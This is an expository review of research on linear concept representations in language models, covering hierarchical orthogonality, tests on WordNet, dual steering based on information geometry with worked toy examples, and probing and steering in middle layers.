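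Park and colleagues represent a category by the polytope whose corners are the feature vectors of its values. For mammal, bird and fish, the polytope is a triangle. They prove that the polytope is a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions) if the model can produce every possible distribution over the values. If the three corners lay on a line, no vector along that line could make fish more probable without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird. The polytope doesn't represent any order among the values, although Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in hidden states.

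*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the polytope result trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. This seems right about the shape. Three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions, whatever the words are. It is less trivial that the words of each kind gather near one corner. Park and colleagues show this in plots for mammals, birds and fish, but they fitted the vectors to the same words they plotted.

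A vector that exchanges one kind of animal for another can still change the total probability of animal words. Suppose "dog" and "table" each have a probability of 40%, and "owl" and "trout" each have 10%. Adding a tenth of the mammal⇒bird vector lowers the logit of "dog" by 0.9 and raises that of "owl" by 0.9. The total probability of the three animal words falls from 60% to 56%.

### Right angles in a hierarchy

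In this example, the animal vector (1, 1, 1) is at the centre of the triangle and perpendicular to it. Its dot product with mammal⇒bird is −3 + 3 = 0, and its dot product with mammal minus animal, (2, −1, −1), is also 0. So the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

Park and colleagues' theorem of hierarchical orthogonality generalises this:

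- If z is subordinate to w, then ℓ_w is orthogonal to ℓ_z − ℓ_w. For example, animal is orthogonal to mammal − animal.
- A feature is orthogonal to any contrast subordinate to it, as animal is to mammal⇒bird.
- A contrast is orthogonal to any contrast within one of its values, as plant⇒animal is to mammal⇒bird.
- Successive refinements are orthogonal, as mammal − animal is to dog − mammal.

The vector mammal − animal should be orthogonal to the animal vector under a causal inner product. Mammal − animal raises mammals relative to other animals and doesn't affect "table", so it acts as a contrast among animals. Adding the animal vector must not change any such contrast, and a causal inner product makes vectors orthogonal if they represent concepts that can change independently.

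The right angle in the last step depends on the inner product and doesn't follow from the existence of the feature vectors alone. Suppose instead that dog = (1, 0), owl = (1, 1) and table = (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) for animal and (0, 1) for bird both satisfy the theorem on magnitudes. But bird − animal is (−1, 1), and its inner product with the animal vector is −1, while a right angle requires 0. With Gemma-2B's ordinary inner product, Park and colleagues found cosines well away from zero.

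### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took a large set of features from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets in a hierarchy. Each feature includes all the words in its set and in the sets below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

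They estimated each feature's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It looks for a direction along which the feature's words have a high average product but differ little from one another:

u ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w), and ℓ_w = (u·E(g_w)) u, with u scaled to length 1.

Here g_w is the vector of a random word that has the feature, and E is the average. Most features have far fewer words than the model has dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. Park and colleagues therefore used a standard correction (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage) and a pseudo-inverse. The average word vector alone would also work, but the words' dot products with it vary more.

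For each feature, Park and colleagues fitted a vector ℓ_w to 70% of the words with that feature and tested it on the other 30%. A word's score is its inner product with ℓ_w divided by the squared length of ℓ_w, which should be 1 for words with the feature and 0 for others. In Gemma-2B, the held-out words scored near 1 for most features, and random words scored near 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results for nouns.

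So the words in a WordNet set share something that extends to words outside the training sample. Part of this similarity may be in spelling or word form rather than meaning, because a random split can put "dog" in the training words and "dogs" in the test words. The random words are also an easy comparison because they come from the whole vocabulary. Comparing mammals with birds would be a harder test of the mammal vector.

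Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a contrast vector of length 1 changes the log-odds between words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs:

| Contrast added | Change for its own pairs | Subordinate contrast | Change for its pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal⇒food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
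| scientist⇒contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete⇒player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages match the prediction, though the vectors were again fitted to the same words. But the definition requires the odds to stay the same for every subordinate pair, not just on average. A log-odds change of 1.2 multiplies or divides the odds between a mammal and a reptile by more than three. In whitened coordinates, a vector of length 1 changes the log-odds between two random words by about 1.4 in either direction, so the mammal–reptile pairs are hardly more stable than random ones.

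### How much of the right angle is arithmetic?

To test hierarchical orthogonality, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between child − parent and parent for each feature in the hierarchy. The cosine was close to zero in both models. Because almost any two vectors are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space, the researchers repeated the calculation with a random feature in place of each parent. The cosine was then far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the orthogonality.

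Lee and colleagues object that this control shows very little. If a child vector c and a random vector r are nearly orthogonal, then (c − r)·r is about −‖r‖², which is far from zero whatever the vectors represent. If c and r are equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71.

The result for true parents needs another explanation, because a right angle between p and c − p requires c·p = p·p, so the child c and the parent p can't be orthogonal. Nested word sets alone can produce this. If "sandwich", "running" and "diamond" replace "dog", "owl" and "trout" in the example, as the three members of a made-up category, the vectors stay the same and so do the right angles. More generally, if the words are orthogonal and have squared length s, and each feature's vector is the average of its words, then a parent with N words has squared length s/N. Its dot product with any child is also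 s/N, because each of the child's words also appears in the parent's average.

Park and colleagues give this derivation themselves, because their shuffled vectors also produced right angles. To break the nesting, they estimated each vector from a separate random sample of 70% of the words, so the parent's sample was missing some of the child's words. The cosine fell to around −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for real ones. They conclude that the right angle reflects meaning.

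This control rules out the explanation that the right angle comes only from nested sets of unrelated vectors. For such vectors and a child with half its parent's words, the same arithmetic predicts a cosine of −0.24 after the 70% sampling, close to the measured value. Real word vectors probably avoid this drop because words in a category are similar, so a 70% sample has nearly the same average as the full set. But avoiding the drop only shows that categories form clusters. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the size-weighted average of the child vectors is the parent vector. The inner products of child − parent with parent must then average to zero under the same weights, whatever the words mean. Only the scatter of individual children around zero can provide evidence, and we would expect little scatter in 2,048 dimensions anyway.

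It would help to test concepts whose samples aren't nested. The test of mathematical concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* comes close to this. Every group is a monoid, for example, but texts about groups don't count toward the monoid vector. The whitened vectors of parents and children were nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between child − parent and parent was about −0.67 instead of 0. This result doesn't refute the theorem, because the vectors came from middle-layer hidden states rather than output words. But it suggests that nesting contributes a lot to the WordNet result.

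In Gemma-2B, features that are close in the WordNet hierarchy have similar vectors. The similarity between siblings, such as mammal and bird, is better evidence of learned structure than the similarity between parents and children. Shuffling the word vectors removes the similarity between siblings, but parents and children remain similar because they share words.

Park and colleagues regard this similarity as a prediction of their theory, since both vectors contain the animal vector. But in the three-value example, the mammal and bird vectors are orthogonal even though all the theorem's right angles hold, because the dot product of their remaining parts cancels the contribution of the shared part. The similarity may even be evidence against the theorem on magnitudes. If the bird vector is close to the average of the vectors for bird words, the mammal vector gives birds a positive score, but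 the theorem requires zero.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Siblings might have similar vectors simply because their words appear in similar contexts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words close together in the WordNet hierarchy occur near each other more often in English Wikipedia, after correcting for how common each word is. The average association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, by about 71% per step.

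They then derived what this implies for word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. In the idealised case, the association between two words depends only on their distance in a tree that splits in two at every branching. Swapping the two branches at any branching leaves all distances unchanged. The principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, therefore divide into those that vary only with depth in the tree and those that give two branches opposite signs. Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits appear in order from coarse to fine. In their example, the first split separates plants from animals, and the next separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

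To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each of 21 root words. They compared the leading components predicted by the fitted exponential curve with those of word2vec-style vectors and of Gemma-2B's whitened output vectors. Both matched the predictions substantially better than vectors with shuffled labels. The match was also better than in a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

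Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, including the 70% sampling. The child − parent vector was again nearly orthogonal to the parent vector. The near-right angle can therefore arise just from words being more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy, even if nothing requires the model to change "animal" without changing "mammal against bird".

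This is a convincing alternative to reading the right angles as evidence of such a mechanism. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence causes the geometry in Gemma, because the artificial vectors take their distances from WordNet rather than text. Training models on texts with altered co-occurrence could test the causal claim. The two accounts are compatible, since Park and colleagues say they don't try to explain why training produces linear representations.

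### Concepts as sets of attributes

Co-occurrence and cosine similarity are symmetric, so neither can show whether mammals are animals or animals are mammals. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents this hierarchy by defining a concept through its attributes as well as its members. For instance, a bird can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle has all of these attributes and can also hunt.

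Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap, so adding an attribute never enlarges the region. Eagles have every attribute that defines birds, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region. This condition is weaker than the one in the theorem on magnitudes, because a robin can score higher than a penguin as long as both reach the threshold.

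The concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, which means that any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept included in both, and a join, the most specific concept that includes both. Xiong proves that the half-spaces always produce a lattice. But this follows from a standard result about any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, so random directions would produce one too. Whether the lattice matches human concepts has to be tested empirically.

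Xiong tested this on five WordNet domains, using GPT-4o to choose the attributes and decide which objects have them. Each object's vector was the average of the tested model's last hidden states for its name and synonyms. Xiong used discriminant analysis to find the attribute directions. The two tests were to predict which attributes an object has and which concepts include which others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The baseline uses simple averages.

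| Domain | Attributes | Baseline | Inclusion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5% | 63.7% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Plants | 82.4% | 63.3% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| Food | 80.1% | 68.1% | 75.4% | 55.7% |
| Events | 71.5% | 63.9% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| Cognition | 75.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 56.8% |

Gemma-7B's results were similar. Mistral-7B scored lower on inclusion, and its score for plants, 57.1%, was below the 60.5% baseline. The attribute scores show that linear probes can recover many attributes, and the inclusion scores show that these attributes contain a good deal of information about the hierarchy.

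The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong defines a meet as having all the attributes of both concepts, but the tests use a formula that takes the lower of the two scores for each attribute, which keeps only the attributes both concepts share. The top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", which are dogs but not wolves.

Xiong's attribute directions are probe directions, because they classify objects by their hidden states. The half-space account doesn't predict how adding an attribute direction to a context embedding would change the output.

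## What happens when a probe direction is used for steering?

A researcher can try to change a concept by adding its probe direction β to the hidden state λ. Park and colleagues call this Euclidean steering in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. It always raises the probe's own score, because adding tβ to λ raises β·λ by t times the squared length of β. But it can also change other concepts. In the four-word example, adding the gender probe (1, 0) also made French words more likely.

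A probe measures context embeddings, so it belongs to the dual space, whereas steering needs a vector from the embedding space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that a rule for converting one into the other can work consistently in all coordinate systems only if it uses additional structure, such as an inner product. Euclidean steering implicitly uses the ordinary inner product. The steering vector from the inverse covariance uses the spread of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. Dual steering, a newer method from Park and colleagues, uses the spread of the word vectors weighted by the model's current prediction.

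### The expected word vector

Every context embedding λ gives a probability to each word, so we can calculate the average word vector under those probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

Park and colleagues call this the dual coordinate of λ. In the toy model, it is (0.39, 0.12) after "Long live the" and (1.68, 0.95) after "Vive la". The second coordinate is the probability of a French word, because only "roi" and "reine" have a 1 in that position.

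If the differences between word vectors span the whole space, no two context embeddings have the same φ, so we can describe a prediction by either λ or φ. φ is an average of word vectors, so it lies in the unembedding space, where adding a word direction such as the gender probe makes sense.

The two coordinates also appear together in the standard measure of how much two predictions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

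D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is zero if the predictions are identical and large if Q gives very little probability to something that is likely under P. For two softmax predictions it equals

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ),

where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Information geometry is the study of probability distributions with distances of this kind. Two context embeddings count as close if they lead to similar predictions, even if the vectors themselves are far apart.

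### Two kinds of halfway point

A straight line in λ is usually a curve in φ, and the other way round, so there are two natural ways to move between two predictions. Suppose one text makes "Paris" likely and another makes "Berlin" likely, with these made-up probabilities:

| Word | First text | Second text | Halfway in λ | Halfway in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80% | 1% | 24.2% | 40.5% |
| Berlin | 1% | 80% | 24.2% | 40.5% |
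| the | 19% | 19% | 51.5% | 19.0% |

Halfway in λ, each logit is the average of its two old values, so a word's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its old probabilities. A word does well only if it is plausible after both texts, which is why Park and colleagues compare this kind of interpolation to AND. Halfway in φ, the model averages the two predictions themselves, and a word does well if it is likely after either text, as with OR. (If no λ produces the exact average, the result is the closest prediction the model can make.)

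The λ midpoint provably minimises the sum of D(P_λ ‖ P₀) and D(P_λ ‖ P₁), where P_λ is the new prediction and P₀ and P₁ are the original ones. This sum is large if the new prediction favours something that one of the originals makes unlikely. The φ midpoint minimises the sum of the divergences in the opposite direction, which is large if the new prediction leaves out something that one of the originals makes likely.

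Park and colleagues found the same pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. When λ was halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model assigned a much higher probability to a picture of a black-and-white dog than it did at either end.

This may explain why steering in a straight line through the embedding space can have side effects. As the prediction moves from "king" to "queen", words that are plausible in both contexts may gain probability, even though they were not the most likely continuation in either.

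### The dual steering theorem

Dual steering moves in a straight line in φ instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Many context embeddings λ give the probe score β·λ a target value c. Park and colleagues prove that if one of them has a prediction closest to the original, as measured by D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), it lies on this line.

To see why, take a small step v that leaves the probe score unchanged, so β·v = 0. By the formula above, this step changes the divergence at the rate (φ(λ) − φ(λ₀))·v. At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every such v, so φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be a multiple of β.

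Some change in the prediction is intended. The second part of the theorem shows that the same point also minimises the unintended change if two assumptions hold. First, the probe must give the exact probability of the concept, P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), for every λ. Second, the prediction must be concept-factorizable, which means that the same split between the concept's two values applies to every word pair.

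Park and colleagues consider the text "He is my", with "father" and "mother" as a pair and "friend" as a neutral word. An ideal intervention moves probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". If the vocabulary also contains "uncle" and "aunt", factorizability requires "aunt" to be twice as likely as "uncle" whenever "mother" is twice as likely as "father". *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that factorizability holds exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds. The definition of an unembedding representation is less strict because it lets the steps between paired words differ in length, so the log-odds can differ too.

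The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single item, so "father" and "mother" together become "parent", while neutral words stay as they are. With factorizable predictions, the total divergence splits into two parts:

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ D(W₀ ‖ W_λ) + D(Z₀ ‖ Z_λ).

Here m₀ is the total probability of the paired words before steering, W is the split between the concept's two values, and Z is the off-target distribution. Fixing the probe score fixes W_λ, so the first part is the same for every candidate. Any candidate that minimises the total therefore also minimises the off-target part.

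### Adding "the" to the example

Suppose we add a neutral word to the toy model, γ(the) = (3, 0), and start from λ = (0, 0), where all five words have a probability of 20%. We want to make "queen" e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as "king". This requires the first coordinate of λ to be 1, but the second can take any value.

Adding the gender probe gives (1, 0). Adding the steering direction from the definition, which has a zero product with the language direction, gives (1, −1). Dual steering must keep the second coordinate of φ at its starting value of 0.4, which means the French words keep a total probability of 40%. Solving for this gives (1, 0.45).

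| | Start | Probe added: (1, 0) | Steering direction added: (1, −1) | Dual steering: (1, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 20% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| queen | 20% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| roi | 20% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| reine | 20% | 21.8% | 9.9% | 29.2% |
| the | 20% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| Off-target divergence | 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Both assumptions of the theorem hold exactly here, because the odds of "queen" against "king" always equal the odds of "reine" against "roi", and the probe (1, 0) gives the logarithm of those odds. As the theorem predicts, dual steering has the smallest off-target divergence, but it still increases the probability of "the" from 20% to 51%. We could hold "the" at 20% by moving to (1, 2.03), but then French words would have 76% of the probability and the divergence would rise to 0.69.

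Only adding (1, −1) keeps "king" and "roi" equally likely. After dual steering, "roi" is over four times as likely as "king". So the method with the fewest side effects by one criterion has the most by the other. Saying that a method "leaves language unchanged" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the total probability of French words or to their share among the four royal words. Dual steering keeps the total at 40% but raises the share from 50% to 81%. Adding (1, −1) keeps the share at 50% but lowers the total to 13.5%.

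The two criteria conflict here because there are only two dimensions. If "the" were at (3, 0, 1) and the other words had 0 in the third coordinate, λ = (1, −1, −2.38) would satisfy both. "King" and "roi" would stay level, and "the" would stay at 20%. The off-target divergence would be zero, the smallest possible, so dual steering would find this point. A real model has thousands of dimensions but far more words, so we should expect the two criteria to agree in some contexts and conflict in others.

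Unlike Euclidean steering, dual steering doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rewrite the toy model so that the word directions for gender and language are orthogonal, adding the gender probe brings "the" to 73%, compared with 59% in the original version. Dual steering brings it to 51% in both versions.

### Why fixed log-odds aren't enough

Park and colleagues use this distinction to criticise their own earlier experiments. Their steering test on LLaMA-2 plotted only the log-odds of "queen" and "King" against "king". These log-odds contain no information about the other words. In the toy model, the direction (1, −1) would pass this kind of test perfectly, because the log-odds of "roi" against "king" stay at zero even as both words fall from 20% to 3.6%.

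The same change in log-odds can also have very different effects on probability. Raising the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 0 to 1 raises the share of the pair's combined probability that goes to "queen" from 50% to 73%, while raising them from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

This criticism is fair if the purpose of steering is to control what the model writes, since the model samples from probabilities, but it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong. The intervention theorem is about whether a vector changes one concept independently of another, and the odds between "king" and "roi" measure this more directly than the total probability of "the" does. Such odds can change even when off-target divergence is low, as (1, 0.45) shows.

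### Computing the path

We can't always add tβ to φ and find a matching λ, because φ is a weighted average of word vectors and so must lie inside the shape they enclose. In the five-word example, φ starts at (1.4, 0.4) and reaches the edge of this shape at (2.6, 0.4). The prediction there would be 60% "the", 40% "reine" and exactly zero for everything else, which no finite λ can produce.

Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. For a small change Δλ, the change in φ is approximately

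Cov(γ | λ) Δλ,

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. To move φ by εβ, we have to solve Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ.

At λ = (0, 0), the matrix is [1.04, 0.04; 0.04, 0.24], so the first step is in the direction (1, −0.17). The causal inner product gives the same direction, because all words are equally likely at this point. But the path soon turns upward and ends at (1, 0.45). Continuing in the first direction to (1, −0.17) would give an off-target divergence of 0.44, which is worse than adding the probe.

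Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that, for a small steering vector v, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ v·(Cov(γ | λ)v), which is half the variance of the logit changes under the current prediction. They stress that the approximation is local. It gives a total divergence of 0.52 for (1, −0.17), where the true value is 0.53, and 0.56 for (1, 0.45), where the true value is 0.49, so it ranks the two points in the wrong order.

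A second difficulty is that the equation often has no solution. If a model gives almost all the probability to "father" and "uncle", the likely word vectors don't vary in the direction from "father" to "mother", so the covariance matrix is numerically singular. Park and colleagues add a small number α to its diagonal. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Compute Cov(γ | λ) from the current prediction.
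2. Solve (Cov(γ | λ) + αI)v = β for v.
3. Scale v to a fixed length, add it to λ, and compute the new prediction.

The method uses α = 0.005. In directions where the likely words don't vary, αI dominates and the method takes an ordinary Euclidean step. This spreads the prediction over more words, so the covariance becomes informative again. Steering stops when the target value of the concept reaches a probability of 99.99%.

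Suppose the toy model gives "king" and "roi" nearly all the probability, split equally. The covariance matrix is then close to [0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], which has no inverse. With α = 0.005, the algorithm moves in the direction (1, −0.98), almost exactly the steering direction (1, −1). As long as these two words have nearly all the probability, the way to change gender with the smallest side effects is to keep their probabilities equal. The two criteria for side effects therefore conflict in this example only when "the" has a noticeable probability.

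The theorem's predictions are the same in every coordinate system, but the added term αI depends on the ordinary inner product, so the algorithm's predictions are only approximately the same. The approximation is worse when the covariance is close to singular.

For a large model, the matrix takes a lot of computation. Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely ones at each step, which introduces almost no error. They then solve the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which needs about 20 matrix-vector multiplications and never constructs the full matrix.

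### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and translation from English to French on Gemma-3-4B. They sampled words the model produced after phrases such as "I don't want to" and used Claude to build over 300 word pairs from them. Translations aren't always one-to-one, so they pooled "purchase" and "buy", which both correspond to "acheter".

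The probes came from the two groups of web contexts described earlier. A context counted toward a group only if its three most likely next words all had the right value and a combined probability of at least 70%. The primal mean difference probe is the difference between the groups' average λ, and the dual mean difference probe is the difference between their average φ. Both probes separated held-out contexts well.

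In MetaCLIP-2, a caption serves as the text and a collection of images as the vocabulary. The images are photographs from the COCO dataset and generated pictures of coloured shapes. For dog⇒cat, a picture of a dog with a bicycle and one of a cat with a bicycle form a pair. A picture of a cat with a dog has no matching picture and counts as neutral.

Three metrics track side effects as the target value becomes more likely:

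- The total probability of all paired words or images should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering should stay near zero.
- The ranking of the off-target items should stay the same. For each item, Park and colleagues take the change in 1/rank and weight it by the item's original probability. If an item with a probability of 50% falls from first to second place, this adds 0.25 to the score.

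In one Gemma example, the text was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the steering was meant to turn verbs into their third-person forms. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering eventually produced the third-person forms too, but first moved much of the probability to "to". In MetaCLIP-2, Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" toward dogs made the neutral picture of a cat and a dog together the top result partway through. This resembles the AND-like behaviour of interpolation in λ, since that picture fits both captions.

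Dual steering outperformed Euclidean steering on all three metrics across the tested concepts, with either probe. The test is fair because it compares the methods at the same target probability, and the results are good evidence that the covariance helps at the last layer. The advantage in KL divergence is partly by design, because dual steering minimises this divergence if the theorem's assumptions hold.

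The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly in practice. It requires the probe score to determine the concept's probability, but Park and colleagues found that dual-steered embeddings usually had a lower probability of the target value than ordinary contexts with the same probe score. The experiment shows that the method can still work when this assumption fails, but the theorem doesn't establish how large a failure the method can tolerate.

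All three metrics also cover only the next token or image. Entesari and colleagues worked with longer outputs. They searched for steering vectors that raise a reward, such as a score for helpful answers or working code, and used the covariance to apply a quadratic penalty to the vectors. Their method reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its outputs were about as diverse and coherent as those from sampling several answers and keeping the best one. This suggests that the penalty is practical for generating text, although they steered toward rewards rather than single concepts.

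### When adding a vector works well

Euclidean steering sometimes has few side effects, and the divergence formula helps explain when. Adding a vector δ to λ also solves a minimisation problem, but with the divergence in the opposite direction, D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀), and with a fixed value of δ·φ instead of β·λ. For factorizable predictions this divergence is

m_λ D(W_λ ‖ W₀) + D(Z_λ ‖ Z₀),

where m_λ is the total probability of the paired words after steering. Unlike m₀, it depends on where we end up. Moving probability away from the paired words makes the change in the concept count for less, so the minimum tends to favour neutral words. In the toy model, the paired words start with 80% of the probability and keep only 27% at (1, −1), compared with 49% after dual steering.

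This incentive disappears if m_λ stays roughly constant. Park and colleagues expect m_λ to do so when the paired words already have almost all the probability and the added vector raises their logits more than those of neutral words. The toy model doesn't meet the second condition because the gender probe raises the logit of "the" more than that of any other word.

The condition often held for the primal mean difference. Adding this difference to λ kept the total probability of the pairs roughly constant for several concepts, so the off-target divergence stayed low. But the ranking of off-target items could change considerably, so Park and colleagues still recommend dual steering.

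The primal mean difference also avoids the type mismatch, because it is a difference between context embeddings. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, adds this vector to hidden states. The case against Euclidean steering is therefore strongest for directions that are probes, such as those from logistic regression or word pairs, and weaker for differences between context embeddings.

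### The limit to the last layer

The theorem and the experiments apply only where a softmax turns the steered vector directly into probabilities. Most steering is done in earlier layers, and Park and colleagues leave open how the geometry carries over to them. Wang and colleagues extend the covariance to earlier layers by accounting for how the remaining layers transform a small change. In GPT-2 Small, steering along the probe without this correction caused 1.3 times as much off-target divergence as steering with it in the median case. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the difference was larger in the early and middle layers but no longer significant about three-quarters of the way through.

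*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tried a different correction, restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what made the original probes poor steering vectors therefore contributed little to detecting the concept.

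## How are concept subspaces found in the middle layers?

The theorems about the two spaces depend on the softmax formula, which applies only after the last layer. A vector added after an earlier layer ℓ passes through the later layers, which aren't linear, so it can raise the odds of "queen" against "king" in one text and lower them in another. Attention can also carry the change to later positions in the text.

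Most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers, where the evidence for linear structure is often strongest. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering vectors for sentiment worked best in the middle of the network and less well toward the end. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer was the best place to probe and steer for traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues consider the cause of this pattern an open problem. Part of the reason may be that the final hidden state only has to support the prediction of one token, whereas the middle layers also prepare information for predicting later tokens.

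Most methods start from the hidden states. Researchers record a model's hidden states on many texts, label each text with its value for a concept, and look for a subspace that captures how the hidden states differ with that value. One can also carry output-word vectors back to earlier layers.

### Decodable or used?

A concept is decodable at a layer if a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state. The model uses the concept there if changing that part of the hidden state changes the output in the same way as changing the concept in the text. Lee and colleagues argue that the literature often conflates these two claims, and they propose a definition that separates them. It always refers to a particular model, layer, concept and set of texts. The concept is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

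E[loss(W h_ℓ(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where y(x) is the concept's true value for the text x, E is the average over the texts, and ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. A claim about use also requires an intervention on h_ℓ and a check that the output changes accordingly.

The result can depend on how we define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But probes that distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

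Whether a relation is represented linearly can also depend on the training data. One study looked for a linear map from the hidden state of a subject, such as a country, to that of a related object, such as its capital. Such maps tended to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, like country and capital, but not for rarer combinations like company and CEO.

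### Averages and probe weights

Suppose a middle layer has only two dimensions, and we have recorded the hidden states of four English and four French texts:

| Language | Hidden states | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| French | (5, 1), (1, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) |

The simplest estimate of the language direction is the difference of means,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀ = (3, 0).

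Because δ is the average French hidden state minus the average English one, adding it always moves the English average onto the French average. In this example, it also moves every English state onto a French one. But δ isn't guaranteed to separate the languages. Here they overlap along the first coordinate, where one English text is at 2 and one French text is at 1.

Linear discriminant analysis also takes into account how the hidden states vary within each language. Its direction is

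w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. In the example, Σ = [2, 1; 1, 1], so w = (3, −3), which has the same direction as (1, −1). The inner product with (1, −1) is at most 1 for the English texts and at least 2 for the French ones, so this probe separates them perfectly. The second coordinate has the same average in both languages, but the probe uses it to cancel variation in the first coordinate that has nothing to do with language. If the hidden states of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier does better on average.

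The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the probe direction is again a poor choice for steering. Adding (1.5, −1.5) raises the probe's score by 3, just as adding (3, 0) does, but it also lowers the average English text's second coordinate to −1.5, below that of any text in either language. The later layers may never have received such hidden states during training.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses the span of the class means for a concept with more than two values. The method subtracts the overall mean μ from the mean μ_v of each value v, multiplies the result by √(N_v/N), where N_v is the number of the N examples that have value v, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the rows vary most. The method keeps a direction only if its singular value is larger than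 99% of the corresponding values from 1,000 random relabelings of the examples. This tests whether the class means differ by more than chance would produce, but not whether a probe would be accurate on new examples.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from the cross-covariance between hidden states and targets,

C = (1/n) HᵀY,

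where each row of H is a hidden state and the same row of Y is its target. They keep the leading singular vectors on the hidden-state side until these account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. No other subspace of the same size captures more of the covariance with the targets. If the columns of Y simply mark the values of a concept and we center H, each column of C is (N_v/n)(μ_v − μ), so the full set of singular vectors spans the same subspace as the class means.

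Tang and colleagues' method is not generally equivalent to taking the leading directions of a linear probe's weights, although they describe it that way. A least-squares probe has the weights Cov(h)⁻¹C, which in the example point along (1, −1), whereas the cross-covariance C points along (1, 0). Tang and colleagues themselves prove that recovering the subspace on which the target depends requires multiplying by the inverse covariance. The two methods agree only if the covariance matrix maps the subspace to itself, for example if the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

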